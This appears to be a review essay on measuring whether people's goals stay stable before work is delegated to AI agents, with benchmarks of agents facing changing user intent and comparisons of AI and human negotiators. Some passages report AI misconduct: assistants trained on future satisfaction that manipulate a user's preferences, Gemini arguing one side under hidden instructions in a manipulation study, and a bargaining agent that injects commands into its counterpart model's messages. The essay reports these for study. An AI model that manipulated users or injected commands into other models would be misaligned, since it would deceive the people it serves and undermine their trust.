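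Slow promotion and fast demotion are a sensible way to catch a system that makes mistakes. But if a system keeps meeting an outdated criterion, nothing triggers the demotion. Bara wrote the framework for work such as reports and code, and it is poorly suited to tasks where nobody has time to review. Applied literally to a closed-loop insulin system, it would require a person to approve each dose. The framework has not yet been tested in field trials, and Bara describes its thresholds as estimates that still need calibrating.

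Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, worry that teams build AI agents where simpler software would do. They propose an Agency Justification Record, a form that the team completes before choosing a design. It favours an agent if the steps can't be fixed in advance, the information is unstructured, the work spans several computer systems, someone can check progress along the way, the team can limit the harm, and the agent would beat a simpler option by a stated margin.

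This nearly reverses the popular rule, since the form counts an open-ended task in favour of using an AI agent. However, the form treats only the route to the goal as open-ended. In its main example, an agent coordinates patients' discharge from hospital, and the team commits beforehand to a 20% reduction in delays and medication errors over 90 patients. The form has no question about whether the clinicians will still think those are the right measures after the ninetieth patient. Its companion policy mainly covers changes to the system, by requiring new tests when someone upgrades the model. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners and have not yet tried either document on a real project.

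*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) presents the largest scheme, the Agent Delegability Index of October 2026. Two Claude models rated all 18,796 task descriptions in O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, on a scale from 0 (no meaningful role for an agent) to 3 (full delegation). The ratings imply that 35.2% of the world's working time goes to tasks that agents could do at least in part, and 2.5% to tasks they could do entirely.

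The index was validated better than the other schemes but less well than planned. Three independent people were supposed to rate 1,500 tasks each. Instead, a group led by one of the two authors, with help from students, rated 300 without seeing the models' answers. The human and model ratings matched well, with a weighted kappa (another measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.85. But the main model's average rating rose from 1.04 to 1.53 when its instructions described it as a coding agent with tools. The index also correlates at 0.93 with an older index of how much language models could speed up each occupation, so it ranks occupations in nearly the same order.

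For full delegation, an agent must be able to finish the task "given only the goal and access". The rater therefore takes the goal as fixed and judges whether an agent could reach it. This judgment is useful, but it doesn't show whether the goal will last.

### A test that uses past cases

A hold rate has to come from cases in which people had a criterion at the start and can say afterwards whether it was still right. A test could run in five steps:

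1. Write the success criterion before seeing how the cases turned out.
2. Have several experts apply it separately to past cases, and measure how far they agree.
3. Ask the people with authority over each case whether they still endorse the criterion.
4. Sort every change by kind.
5. Check whether the AI agent could itself influence what people say they want.

These steps come from existing study designs, but nobody has validated the procedure as a whole. In particular, nobody has shown that tasks with a high hold rate go better once people delegate them.

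Suppose a law firm is considering an AI agent for two jobs. Task A is renewing clients' patents. The criterion is that every patent on the client's list stays in force and the client pays no late fees. Task B is settling commercial disputes. The criterion is that the client gets the largest payment available by their deadline without a trial. The firm has several hundred closed files for each task.

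### Writing the criterion first

People find it hard to write criteria without looking at results. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine participants wrote criteria for a language model that picked out names from tweets, and graded its answers. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of mistakes they had not expected, and also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them began with the rule that everything the model picked out must be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. The paper calls this *criteria drift* and describes a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade the answers but need to grade answers to discover their criteria.

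*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found the same among both subject experts and ordinary users. It raises the question of how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular answers people saw. Some revisions are clearly improvements. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that adds criteria during a model's training as new weaknesses appear. The added criteria included demands for evidence and rules against needless detail.

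The law firm can deal with this by dividing its files into two piles. The lawyers read 30 files from the first pile and rewrite the criterion as often as they like. Then they fix the wording and test it on 150 files from the second pile, which none of them has opened. Details that differ between clients, such as the deadline, come from each client's first letter. If the test goes badly and the lawyers change the wording again, they need to test it on new files. Otherwise they could try twenty versions and keep the one that happened to suit those 150 clients.

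### Agreement before stability

Next, several lawyers read the 150 files separately and decide whether each result met the criterion. If they disagree, the criterion means different things to different readers, and asking clients whether they still endorse it would be pointless.

The raw percentage of agreement can make a criterion look more reliable than it is. Suppose two lawyers each answer "met" for 90% of the files and give the same answer for 88%. If they had answered at random in those proportions, both would say "met" for 81% of files and both would say "not met" for 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 18 percentage points their actual agreement covers. Here it is (88 − 82) / 18, or 0.33, which is poor for a criterion meant to guide a machine.

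There is no natural cut-off, but the firm should choose one before it sees the results. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, for instance, registered a minimum alpha of 0.60 for their index before the main round of ratings began.

### Asking again afterwards

The lawyers can judge whether a settlement met the criterion, but only the client can say whether the criterion was the right one. One answer doesn't determine the other. A client who lost may still say that a quick payment was the right aim, while another who received more than she hoped for may wish the firm had tried to save her relationship with the supplier.

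*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies that asked patients at least twice about their goals or the treatments they wanted. In 10 of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their answer at least once. Answers often changed when patients' health or mood changed, or when patients had a poor understanding of their prognosis. The review concludes that doctors should prepare patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded long before.

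These figures count any change during the study, so they are not hold rates. Among the 15 better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients whose answers changed. Asking more often can catch real changes that would otherwise be missed, but it also gives people more chances to answer carelessly. If 5% of patients give a stray answer each time, 5% will appear to have changed after one repeat question and 26% after six, even if nobody changed their mind. The firm should therefore ask every client at the same point, and ask a small group again a few days later to see how often answers differ for no reason.

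The same people can also hold some goals more steadily than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and had them rate the importance of six aims. For each of five aims, including comfort and independence, at least 80% of participants gave a stable rating throughout. For extending life, only 61% did. The overall share who called extending life important changed little, from 43% at the start to 39% at the end, even though about two in five people had changed their rating. The firm therefore has to track individuals to measure a hold rate, and it needs a separate rate for each criterion.

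### Sorting the changes

In this example, 147 of the 150 patent clients still endorse the criterion. In the dispute files, 69 of the 150 clients asked for something different at some point. The lawyers sort these requests with the two questions used earlier for the cancer patient.

| What changed in the 150 dispute files | Files | Did the criterion hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81 | Yes |
| Means, such as switching from letters to mediation | 30 | Yes |
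| Disclosed goal, such as keeping the dispute out of the press | 14 | No, but a better first interview might have caught it |
| Revised goal, such as coming to prefer an apology to more money | 18 | No |
| Disputed goal, such as two directors wanting different things | 7 | No |

The hold rate is 111 out of 150, or 74%. If the firm had counted every request as a failure, the rate would have been 54%. If better interviews brought out all 14 disclosed goals, the rate could reach 83%.

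Software engineers have sorted changes this way too. *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (2019) identifies seven reasons why a project's requirements change. Three are failures to get the right information, such as ambiguous requirements and poor communication. Two others, staff changes and dependence on outside parties, are beyond the team's control. Staff changes are also worth looking for in the law firm's files, because a new managing director may reject a criterion her predecessor would still defend.

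Sorting depends on knowing people's reasons, which behaviour alone often doesn't reveal. When the negotiators on Inspire turned down contracts with higher scores, nobody could tell how many had changed their preferences. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with machines. Its review of 240 testing practices found no accepted criterion for whether an AI system has drifted from its goal. A planning system that reorders its priorities because of new intelligence looks the same from outside as one that has misread the commander's intent. The paper is about whether the system keeps to its goal, whereas a hold rate is about whether the people it works for keep to theirs. A system can pass the paper's kind of test and still fail the client by pursuing an aim she has dropped.

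At least two lawyers should therefore sort the changes independently, using notes and interviews, and be free to answer "can't tell". If many of their answers are "can't tell", the firm doesn't yet know why its clients change their minds.

### Whether the agent causes the change

Asking people afterwards assumes that the AI system has not influenced their answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example of how it can. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. It therefore supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly satisfied.

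If asked at that point, Alice would reject her first criterion and approve of what the assistant did. A lawyer classifying her case would record that she revised her goal and the assistant noticed in time, so the case would look like a success.

A second example from Carroll and colleagues quantifies the incentive. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he rates the first one he sees at −100. But seeing it makes him like them, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as they come in will therefore do best by changing his preferences, as long as it expects to interact with him for more than two rounds.

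Old files can't reveal this kind of influence, because no AI agent took part in them. The firm would need new cases and a comparison group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides a design. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, participants rated their opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. Others read a set of cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, everyone rated their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, including with money.

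The conversations could change both beliefs and behaviour. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, so the firm could not rule out influence just by searching transcripts for those tactics. Results also differed between subjects and countries, so a reassuring result from patent clients would not carry over to disputes.

The law firm could randomly assign new clients either to discuss their options with the agent or to read the same information in a letter. Suppose 30 of 150 clients drop their first criterion after talking to the agent, compared with 15 of 150 who read the letter. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 18. Since both groups received the same facts, the conversation probably caused the difference. It may have helped clients think, or it may have pushed them towards settlements that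 are easy for the agent to obtain. To find out which, the firm would have to look at what clients chose instead and who benefited.

### From a hold rate to an expected loss

A change of goal does damage only if the agent misses it, or notices too late. The expected loss per case is therefore

(1 − hold rate) × (1 − share of changes noticed in time) × loss from a missed change.

Suppose the agent notices 80% of changes in time, a missed change costs $50,000, and using the agent instead of a lawyer saves the firm $400 per case. These figures are invented, and the firm would have to measure the actual detection rate.

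| | Task A: patents | Task B: disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the criterion held | 147 of 150 | 111 of 150 |
| Hold rate | 98% | 74% |
| 95% interval for the hold rate | 94.3% to 99.3% | 66.4% to 80.4% |
| Expected loss per case | 0.02 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $200 | 0.26 × 0.2 × $50,000 = $2,600 |
| Expected loss across the interval | $70 to $570 | $1,960 to $3,360 |
| Saving per case | $400 | $400 |

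Task B fails by a wide margin, and it would still fail at the top of its interval. Better interviews wouldn't be enough to change this, since a hold rate of 83% still leaves an expected loss of about $1,700.

The firm should test more cases before handing over patent renewals, even though its lawyers have seen the criterion fail only three times in 150 files. At the observed hold rate of 98%, the expected loss from Task A is half of what the agent saves. But the 150 files are also compatible with a hold rate of 94.3%, at which the expected loss is about $570, more than the agent saves. The break-even rate is 96%, and if the observed rate stayed at 98%, the firm would need about 370 files before the lower end of the interval reached that level.

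Those three failures are also far too few to show how well an agent notices changes. Even an agent that caught all three could have a true detection rate as low as 44%, by the same kind of 95% interval. For a task whose goal rarely changes, the firm has to stage cases in which an actor or a script changes the goal, and measure how often the agent notices.

The formula counts no loss when the agent notices a change soon enough, although returning the case to a lawyer takes time. It also leaves out needless interruptions by an agent that keeps asking clients whether they are sure. It covers only losses from changed goals, so losses from other errors, such as forgetting a filing date, must be added separately.

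### A person misses changes too

So far the calculation has compared the agent with a lawyer who never misses a change. Real lawyers sometimes miss changes because they are tired, have too many cases, or are so sure they know what the client wants that they stop asking.

Suppose the firm's lawyers notice 90% of changes in time. On task A, a lawyer's expected loss is $100 per case, and using the agent adds another $100 in losses but saves $400. Even at a hold rate of 94.3%, the agent adds only about $285. The firm could reasonably delegate patent renewals without waiting for 370 files, provided it had measured how often the lawyers and the agent each notice changes. On task B, a lawyer's expected loss is $1,300 and the agent's is $2,600, so the saving is far smaller than the $1,300 difference.

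In general, the agent is worth using if its noticing rate falls short of the person's by less than

saving ÷ ((1 − hold rate) × loss from a missed change).

For patents this is 400 / (0.02 × 50,000), or 40 percentage points, and for disputes it is about 3 points. So an agent can be much worse than a person at noticing changes when the objective is stable, but must be nearly as good, or better, when it is unstable.

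A low hold rate makes it more important to notice when the objective changes, whether a person or an AI does the work, so it isn't by itself a reason to keep a task with people. If the firm's lawyers noticed only 70% of changes in disputes, they would lose $3,900 per case, compared with $2,600 for the agent, and the agent would be the better choice even before counting the saving.

### How the test can mislead

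The closed files may differ from the cases the agent will handle. Clients with a grievance may not answer the firm's letter, or they may be the only ones who do. Suppose the firm had written to 300 patent clients and heard from half of them. If the criterion held for 98% of those who replied and only 90% of those who didn't, the rate for all 300 would be 94% and the expected loss would be $600. This problem is worse in studies of seriously ill patients, because the people who drop out are often the ones whose condition has changed most.

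Even a representative sample goes out of date. If the patent office doubles its fees, more clients may prefer to let weak patents lapse, and the old 98% would no longer apply. Richard and colleagues suggest that when testers can't remove an uncertainty, someone should take responsibility for it and set conditions under which the approval expires. A hold rate could have similar expiry terms, such as a date and a list of events that require a new test.

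People also justify their choices afterwards. A client who has just signed a settlement has a motive to approve of the aim that led to it, as the loan experiment in bargaining suggests, and a lawyer who wrote the criterion has a motive to find that it held. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. The firm can reduce the problem by asking clients shortly before they learn the result, and by showing them three possible criteria without saying which was theirs. It should also write down its own pass mark before opening the files. Arora and colleagues require a threshold in advance for the same reason, because a team that has already built an agent will find some advantage in it.

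Rare disasters are a bigger problem for high-stakes work, because a few hundred cases may contain none. If the criterion held in all 150 files, the true failure rate could still be about 2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure, which is more comparable sieges than police negotiators will ever have.

An average loss can also hide the worst case. If 99 missed changes in 100 cost $50,000 each and the other costs $10 million, the average is about $150,000. That would raise the expected loss on task A from $200 to about $600, yet the firm might see dozens of missed changes before one cost $10 million. Where the worst outcome is a death, the firm or agency should set a separate limit on it, because in an average, enough small savings would offset a death.

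The easiest way to get a high hold rate is to write a criterion so vague that nobody could reject it. "A good result for the client" would probably hold in 150 cases out of 150. The police aim of preserving life held throughout the encounters described earlier, but it did not tell officers how much risk to accept. This is why the agreement between experts has to come before the hold rate:

| | The criterion usually holds | The criterion often fails |
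|---|---|---|
| **Experts agree on how to apply it** | A candidate for delegation | A clear goal that changes, like task B |
| **Experts disagree** | Probably too vague to test | Rewrite it and start again with new files |

Experts can also agree because every case meets the criterion. If three lawyers judge all 150 results "good for the client", they agree perfectly, but the criterion has not distinguished between any two cases. Bara suggests planting known errors to check whether human reviewers catch them, and the firm can test a criterion the same way. It can add a few invented files in which a lawyer served the client badly, for example by accepting a quick, low offer to clear a backlog. If those files also meet the criterion, it is not usable.

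## How AI agents perform when the goal is open-ended or changes

The law firm still needs to know how often an agent notices that a client wants something new. Researchers have measured something close to this by changing the goal partway through thousands of simulated conversations and checking whether AI agents still reach the right result.

### Turning a fixed task into a conversation

A *benchmark* is a set of test tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Most benchmarks give the agent the whole task in one message. Researchers isolate the effect of a changing goal by delivering the same task piece by piece over a conversation and comparing the scores.

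Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, construct the conversation backwards from the finished task. Suppose that task is to book a table at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn:

1. They hold back a detail, so the user mentions only later that the food must be vegan.
2. They invent an earlier value for the user to replace. The user first says New York, then Brooklyn.
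3. They invent an earlier task that leads into the real one. The user first wants to find a restaurant, then to book it.
4. They end the conversation on the original task, so the original grader can score the final answer.

The test covered nine models and 450 tasks, with two changes of each kind per conversation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first when the whole task came in one message and then when it came through the conversation.

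| | School maths (200 tasks) | Database queries (100) | Web search (100) | Software repair (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98 → 82 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99 → 83 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
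| Kimi K2.5 | 97 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

Every score except one fell, but the zeros make the problem look worse than it is, because agents can fail by running out of actions as well as by delivering something the user no longer wants. In software repair, most agents could take 100 actions per user message, such as searching or editing files. GPT 5.1 and several others used them up, mostly on searching. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 also tended to hit the limit, so Tack and colleagues gave those two 200 actions.

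The effect on performance also depends on the kind of change. On the maths problems, GPT 5.5 scored 99% when given the whole task, 97% when the user replaced two values and 87.5% when the user switched tasks twice. In web search, holding back details lowered its score the most, from 65% to 46%. An agent may therefore cope much better when a client changes one figure than when the client decides to renegotiate a supplier's contract instead of suing.

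### Old instructions that stay in the conversation

A conversation in which the user changes their mind is also longer than a single message, and the length alone could lower the agent's score. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces the IntentFlux benchmark, which helps to separate the effect of the changes from the effect of length. Its simulated users replace some values and withdraw some requirements. The researchers included a withdrawn requirement only if still obeying it would change the grader's verdict.

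The researchers first gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 627 tasks, including programming, maths and summaries. Its mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the average number of replaced values and withdrawn requirements rose from 1.6 to 4.7 per conversation. The researchers then tested eight models on 125 tasks. The models got between 58% and 64% of the tasks completely right when the whole task was in one message, but between 18% and 26% in the conversations with the most outdated information. GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 59% to 18%.

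To check the effect of conversation length, the researchers gave another model, Qwen3.5-122B, all the requirements at the start, followed by messages confirming that nothing had changed. It scored 0.734, close to its 0.778 for a single message. It scored 0.469 in conversations of the same length where the requirements did change, so the changes caused most of the drop.

Maths was an exception. On the 21 problems, the score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the long conversations, whether or not anything changed. Some of the maths losses that Tack and colleagues found may therefore come from the extra messages.

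As a remedy, Zhang, Cao and colleagues tried a separate program that updated a list of current requirements after each message and gave the list to the agent. This raised Qwen's mean score from 0.367 to 0.467 on the same 125 tasks. (The 0.367 comes from a different comparison than the 0.469 above, so the two sets of results can't be combined.) With two existing tools that shorten the conversation history, the scores were 0.354 and 0.392, close to the score without help. A shortened history can keep both the old value and the new one without showing which applies.

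However, the explicit list may not have caused the improvement. In a rerun, the full system scored 0.428 and a plain recap that used as much computing scored 0.441, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An organisation could start with the recap, which is simpler to build.

Users can also help by restating their full request after changing it. In 100 simulated errands, such as deliveries and travel bookings, Qwen scored 0.697 when the goal never changed and 0.594 when it did. When the user restated the final request in full at the end, the score was 0.720. But this works only if the user knows what they now want and remembers to state all of it.

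### Changes that nobody announces

In these tests the user states each change. Tack and colleagues even introduce new details with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". Real clients, however, often reveal a new wish only when asked.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues built Drift-Bench++ to test this (*Beyond Oracle Communication*, 2026). It contains 2,543 requests for online shopping or for customer service at a shop or an airline. The simulated user may change goals without announcing it and has limited patience, so the agent can't keep asking questions until it is certain. By default, the user starts with 10 points of patience and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each wrong proposal.

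Every request also starts with a fault, such as a missing detail, so the researchers ran the same requests with and without goal changes. The table shows average scores out of 100 for agents based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| | Online shopping | Shop service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent never asks questions** | 61.6 → 52.5 | 73.4 → 49.9 | 56.9 → 46.6 |
| **Agent asks when unsure** | 62.5 → 54.8 | 86.9 → 67.6 | 62.5 → 55.3 |
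| **Agent also keeps notes, checks its answers and learns from earlier tasks** | 62.7 → 58.0 | 86.4 → 71.4 | 63.1 → 59.5 |

Asking questions helped, and keeping notes mattered more when goals could change. At the shop's service desk, the two agents that asked questions scored about the same when goals stayed fixed, but the one that also kept notes led by about 4 points when goals changed.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues also checked whether failed results would have satisfied the goal the user had just dropped. In conversations where the correct answer had changed, this was true of 8% of failures in online shopping, 41% in airline service and 72% in shop service for the agent that asked when unsure. A stronger model, GPT-5.5 with notes and checks, scored 79.6 in shop service, but 77% of its failures in such conversations still fitted the old goal. A supervisor who compared those results with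 the original request would have approved them.

To see whether such problems occur outside simulations, the researchers examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent service. In 23.7% of the sessions on which two AI judges agreed, what the user asked for differed in some way from what they wanted. That figure includes badly worded requests, so it doesn't measure how often people changed their minds.

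### Three ways to get a change wrong

An agent can miss a change, notice it but still act on the old goal, or accept a change that it should have questioned. A low score doesn't show which of these happened.

An agent that notices a change of goal may still fail to act on it. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, contains 315 customer-service tasks in which the user moves from one goal to another, for instance from checking transactions to disputing one. An agent counted as having recovered if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't transfer the user to a person, so it could say "Of course, let's dispute that charge", do nothing about it, and still count. On the new airline tasks, recovery ranged from 48.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92.2% for GPT-4o, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 79.2%. But Claude did better than GPT-4o on the tasks themselves, scoring 69.9% against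 59.5%.

These models are old now, but newer ones can also lose track of what the user wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted in maths conversations, it answered correctly 96% of the time after the user had replaced two values and 82% of the time after the user had switched tasks twice.

Telling an agent the current goal helps show whether it missed a change or failed to act on it. GPT 5.5 got 80% of database queries right with the whole task in one message and 65% after two switches. When each message also restated everything the user currently wanted, it got 75% right. Losing track of the goal therefore seems to explain about two-thirds of the 15-point drop. In IntentFlux, supplying the correct final requirements raised Qwen's score from 0.367 to 0.549, closing 44% of the gap to 0.778.

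Sticking to the old goal can't explain all of the remaining gap. Zhang, Cao and colleagues found that agents often dropped requirements the user had withdrawn. In one group of tasks, a common error was to put a new value in the wrong field. For example, if a client raises her minimum settlement from $150,000 to $200,000, an agent could drop the old figure but write a letter that mistakenly names $200,000 as her opening demand.

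None of these scores measures whether an agent would question a change it shouldn't accept. All four benchmarks are designed so that the user's latest goal is the right one, so an agent that always works out that goal and obeys it would get top marks. The same agent would raise a bidder's limit whenever the bidder got excited, and let a shift manager rewrite the rules for sending out ambulances. AgentChangeBench counts a transfer to a person as a failure to recover, though that may be the best response to a suspicious request.

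This limits what the benchmarks can show about encounters with people in crisis. In most of the benchmarks, the agent is told that the goal has changed, and a program can check its final answer. A frightened man may only hint at what he wants, and there may be no agreed way to score the outcome. The police also don't work for him, and when the wounded man on the highway asked Hilling to kill him, following his latest stated wish would have been the worst possible response.

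### Open-ended work with a stable goal

A task can also be open-ended without its goal changing. An employer may want the same thing throughout, a good research report, even though nobody can write a program to check whether a report is good.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) evaluates six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Epoch staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

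On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model decide whether its own open-ended work is good enough.

These tasks come from one organisation, and an average of 82% may still save its staff a lot of time. But the results fit the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks that Kapoor and colleagues describe. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. On this view, an organisation whose model excels at checkable problems may still need time to decide who should judge the rest of its output.

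In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reports that the model, which he used before its launch, was very impressive but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder for a busy supervisor to spot.

Open-ended goals and changing goals are therefore separate difficulties, and the tests so far cover them one at a time:

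| | A program can check the result | An expert has to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| **The goal stays the same** | Ordinary benchmarks, where the best models often score very highly | Epoch AI's work tasks, where no model met the standard |
| **The goal changes** | IntentFlux and similar benchmarks, where scores usually fall | Not covered by these tests |

Much high-stakes work with people falls in the bottom right cell. The law firm's disputes belong there whenever a client comes to prefer an apology and someone has to judge whether the wording is good enough. Adding the two kinds of loss wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the total, because an agent that can't tell good work from bad may also find it harder to see what a change requires.

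### Whether the gap is closing

Tack and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, with mixed results. Between GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5, the number of points lost by delivering the task as a conversation fell from 72 to 6 in software repair and from 15 to 8 in web search, but rose from 6 to 9 in database queries and from 16 to 18.5 in maths. The loss in software repair shrank mostly because the newer model no longer ran out of actions.

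None of the 2026 benchmarks of changing goals includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as much better at understanding what users intend, so that people can delegate to it with more confidence. OpenAI also reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, in about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% in about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores show clear progress at carrying out tasks, but they don't measure what happens when the user changes the task halfway.

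General rankings are a poor substitute for that measurement. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If the order can change between two subjects with checkable answers, it may well change again when the goal changes.

The gap may close for changes that users announce, because benchmarks like IntentFlux supply many automatically scored attempts to train on. Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained a smaller model on examples that worked through each update explicitly. Its score on changing tasks rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its score on tasks given in full at the start fell from 0.745 to 0.718. Training an agent to question a doubtful change is harder, because someone first has to decide which changes are doubtful.

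### Running the test on one's own task

The law firm can adapt these methods to its disputes. It starts with 100 closed files for which its lawyers agree on the right final result, and invents an earlier goal for each. Following the earlier goal must produce a result that the lawyers would reject, because otherwise the agent could ignore the change of goal and still pass.

An actor or a second AI system then plays the client. In IntentFlux, an AI system played the user, and 96 of the 100 messages audited faithfully expressed the intended change. The firm should check its own scripts by having a lawyer read the conversation without seeing the answer. If the lawyer can't tell what the client finally wants, the agent should ask, and the firm should give it credit for asking.

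Each file goes through four versions. The results below are invented.

| Version of the same 100 files | Correct results |
|---|---|
| The whole task in one message | 92 |
| Just as many messages, but no change | 90 |
| The client changes the goal halfway | 70 |
| The client changes the goal, then restates it in full before the last step | 84 |

The extra messages reduce the number of correct results by 2, and the change reduces it by 20. A restatement recovers 14 of those 20. So the firm would gain a lot by having the client confirm a written summary before the agent sends anything.

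Next, the lawyers score the 30 failures from the third version against both the old and new goals, and read the conversations. They might find 12 in which the agent never mentioned the change, 8 in which it acknowledged the change but still pursued the old goal, and 10 with unrelated mistakes. A better reminder might fix the first 12. For the next 8, the firm might need a separate check on the final letter, because the agent had already acknowledged the change.

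The firm also needs two sets of conversations that the published benchmarks mostly lack. In the first, the agent should refuse a change or refer it to a lawyer, as when a client's business partner writes to drop the claim without the authority to do so. In the second, the client's goal stays the same, and the lawyers count how often the agent interrupts the client for no reason. Without the second set, an agent that asks "Are you sure?" after every message would score very well.

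Some scripts should only hint at the change. A client might stop asking about the money and start asking whether she will have to meet the supplier again. If every script announces the change, the firm will learn only how its agent handles changes that clients state outright.

The firm's lawyers should handle the same staged conversations, because the published comparisons set each agent against its own score on a simpler version of the task and can't show whether a person would have done better. The firm calculated earlier that it could accept an agent that notices about 3 percentage points fewer changes in disputes than a lawyer does. A hundred conversations are too few to measure a difference that small. If the agent noticed 80 of 100 changes, its true rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Measuring a rate near 90% to within 3 points takes nearly 400 conversations, and comparing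 the agent with the lawyers that precisely takes more than 400 for each. An AI system can play the client in hundreds of conversations cheaply, so the lawyers' time will probably be the main expense.

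## How AI compares with people in negotiation and crisis conversations

The law firm would test the second half of the rule, that people do better than AI when goals are unclear, by giving its lawyers and its agent the same staged conversations. Other comparisons of people and AI give that claim little support so far. AI has bargained about as well as trained students when someone else set the value of each outcome. People beat AI most clearly in debt collection, where the goal is very clear. For conversations with suicidal people, one comparison with professionals tested whether AI could recognise a good reply, a much smaller task than holding the conversation.

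### Bargaining for a score that somebody else wrote

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, all using the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent bargained with every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

Agents told to be warm reached more deals but got less out of each one, while agents told to be dominant got more out of the deals they made. The best all-round agent prepared at length before it spoke, working out its priorities, its walk-away price and the other side's likely aims. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it kept. The agent that kept the most value put commands into its messages that made the other model reveal its position, which would not work on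 a person. Counterparts rated this agent among the worst 4% to deal with.

The competition ranked agents against one another, so it can't show whether any of them would do better than a person. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with business students who had just finished a negotiation course. Each side's score was its share of the surplus, the value a deal creates beyond what both sides would have had without it. If a seller would accept as little as $400,000 for a building and a buyer would pay up to $500,000, the surplus is $100,000, and the price determines how they split it.

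In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, OpenAI's GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students took 39.7%. At that split, the price in the example would be about $439,700. But GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no two students bargained with each other over the same property, so part of its lead may come from having the easier role.

The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several issues, and the students and GPT-5 took turns in both roles. The students got 53.8% and GPT-5 got 46.2%, a difference that could be chance over 40 negotiations. The AI's advantage may have disappeared because the task was more complicated, or because the students had just been coached on bargaining over several issues.

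In a third exercise, pairs of students reached 87% of the highest joint value available. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80%. Whether AI did better than the students therefore depended on the model, even though both models were from the same year.

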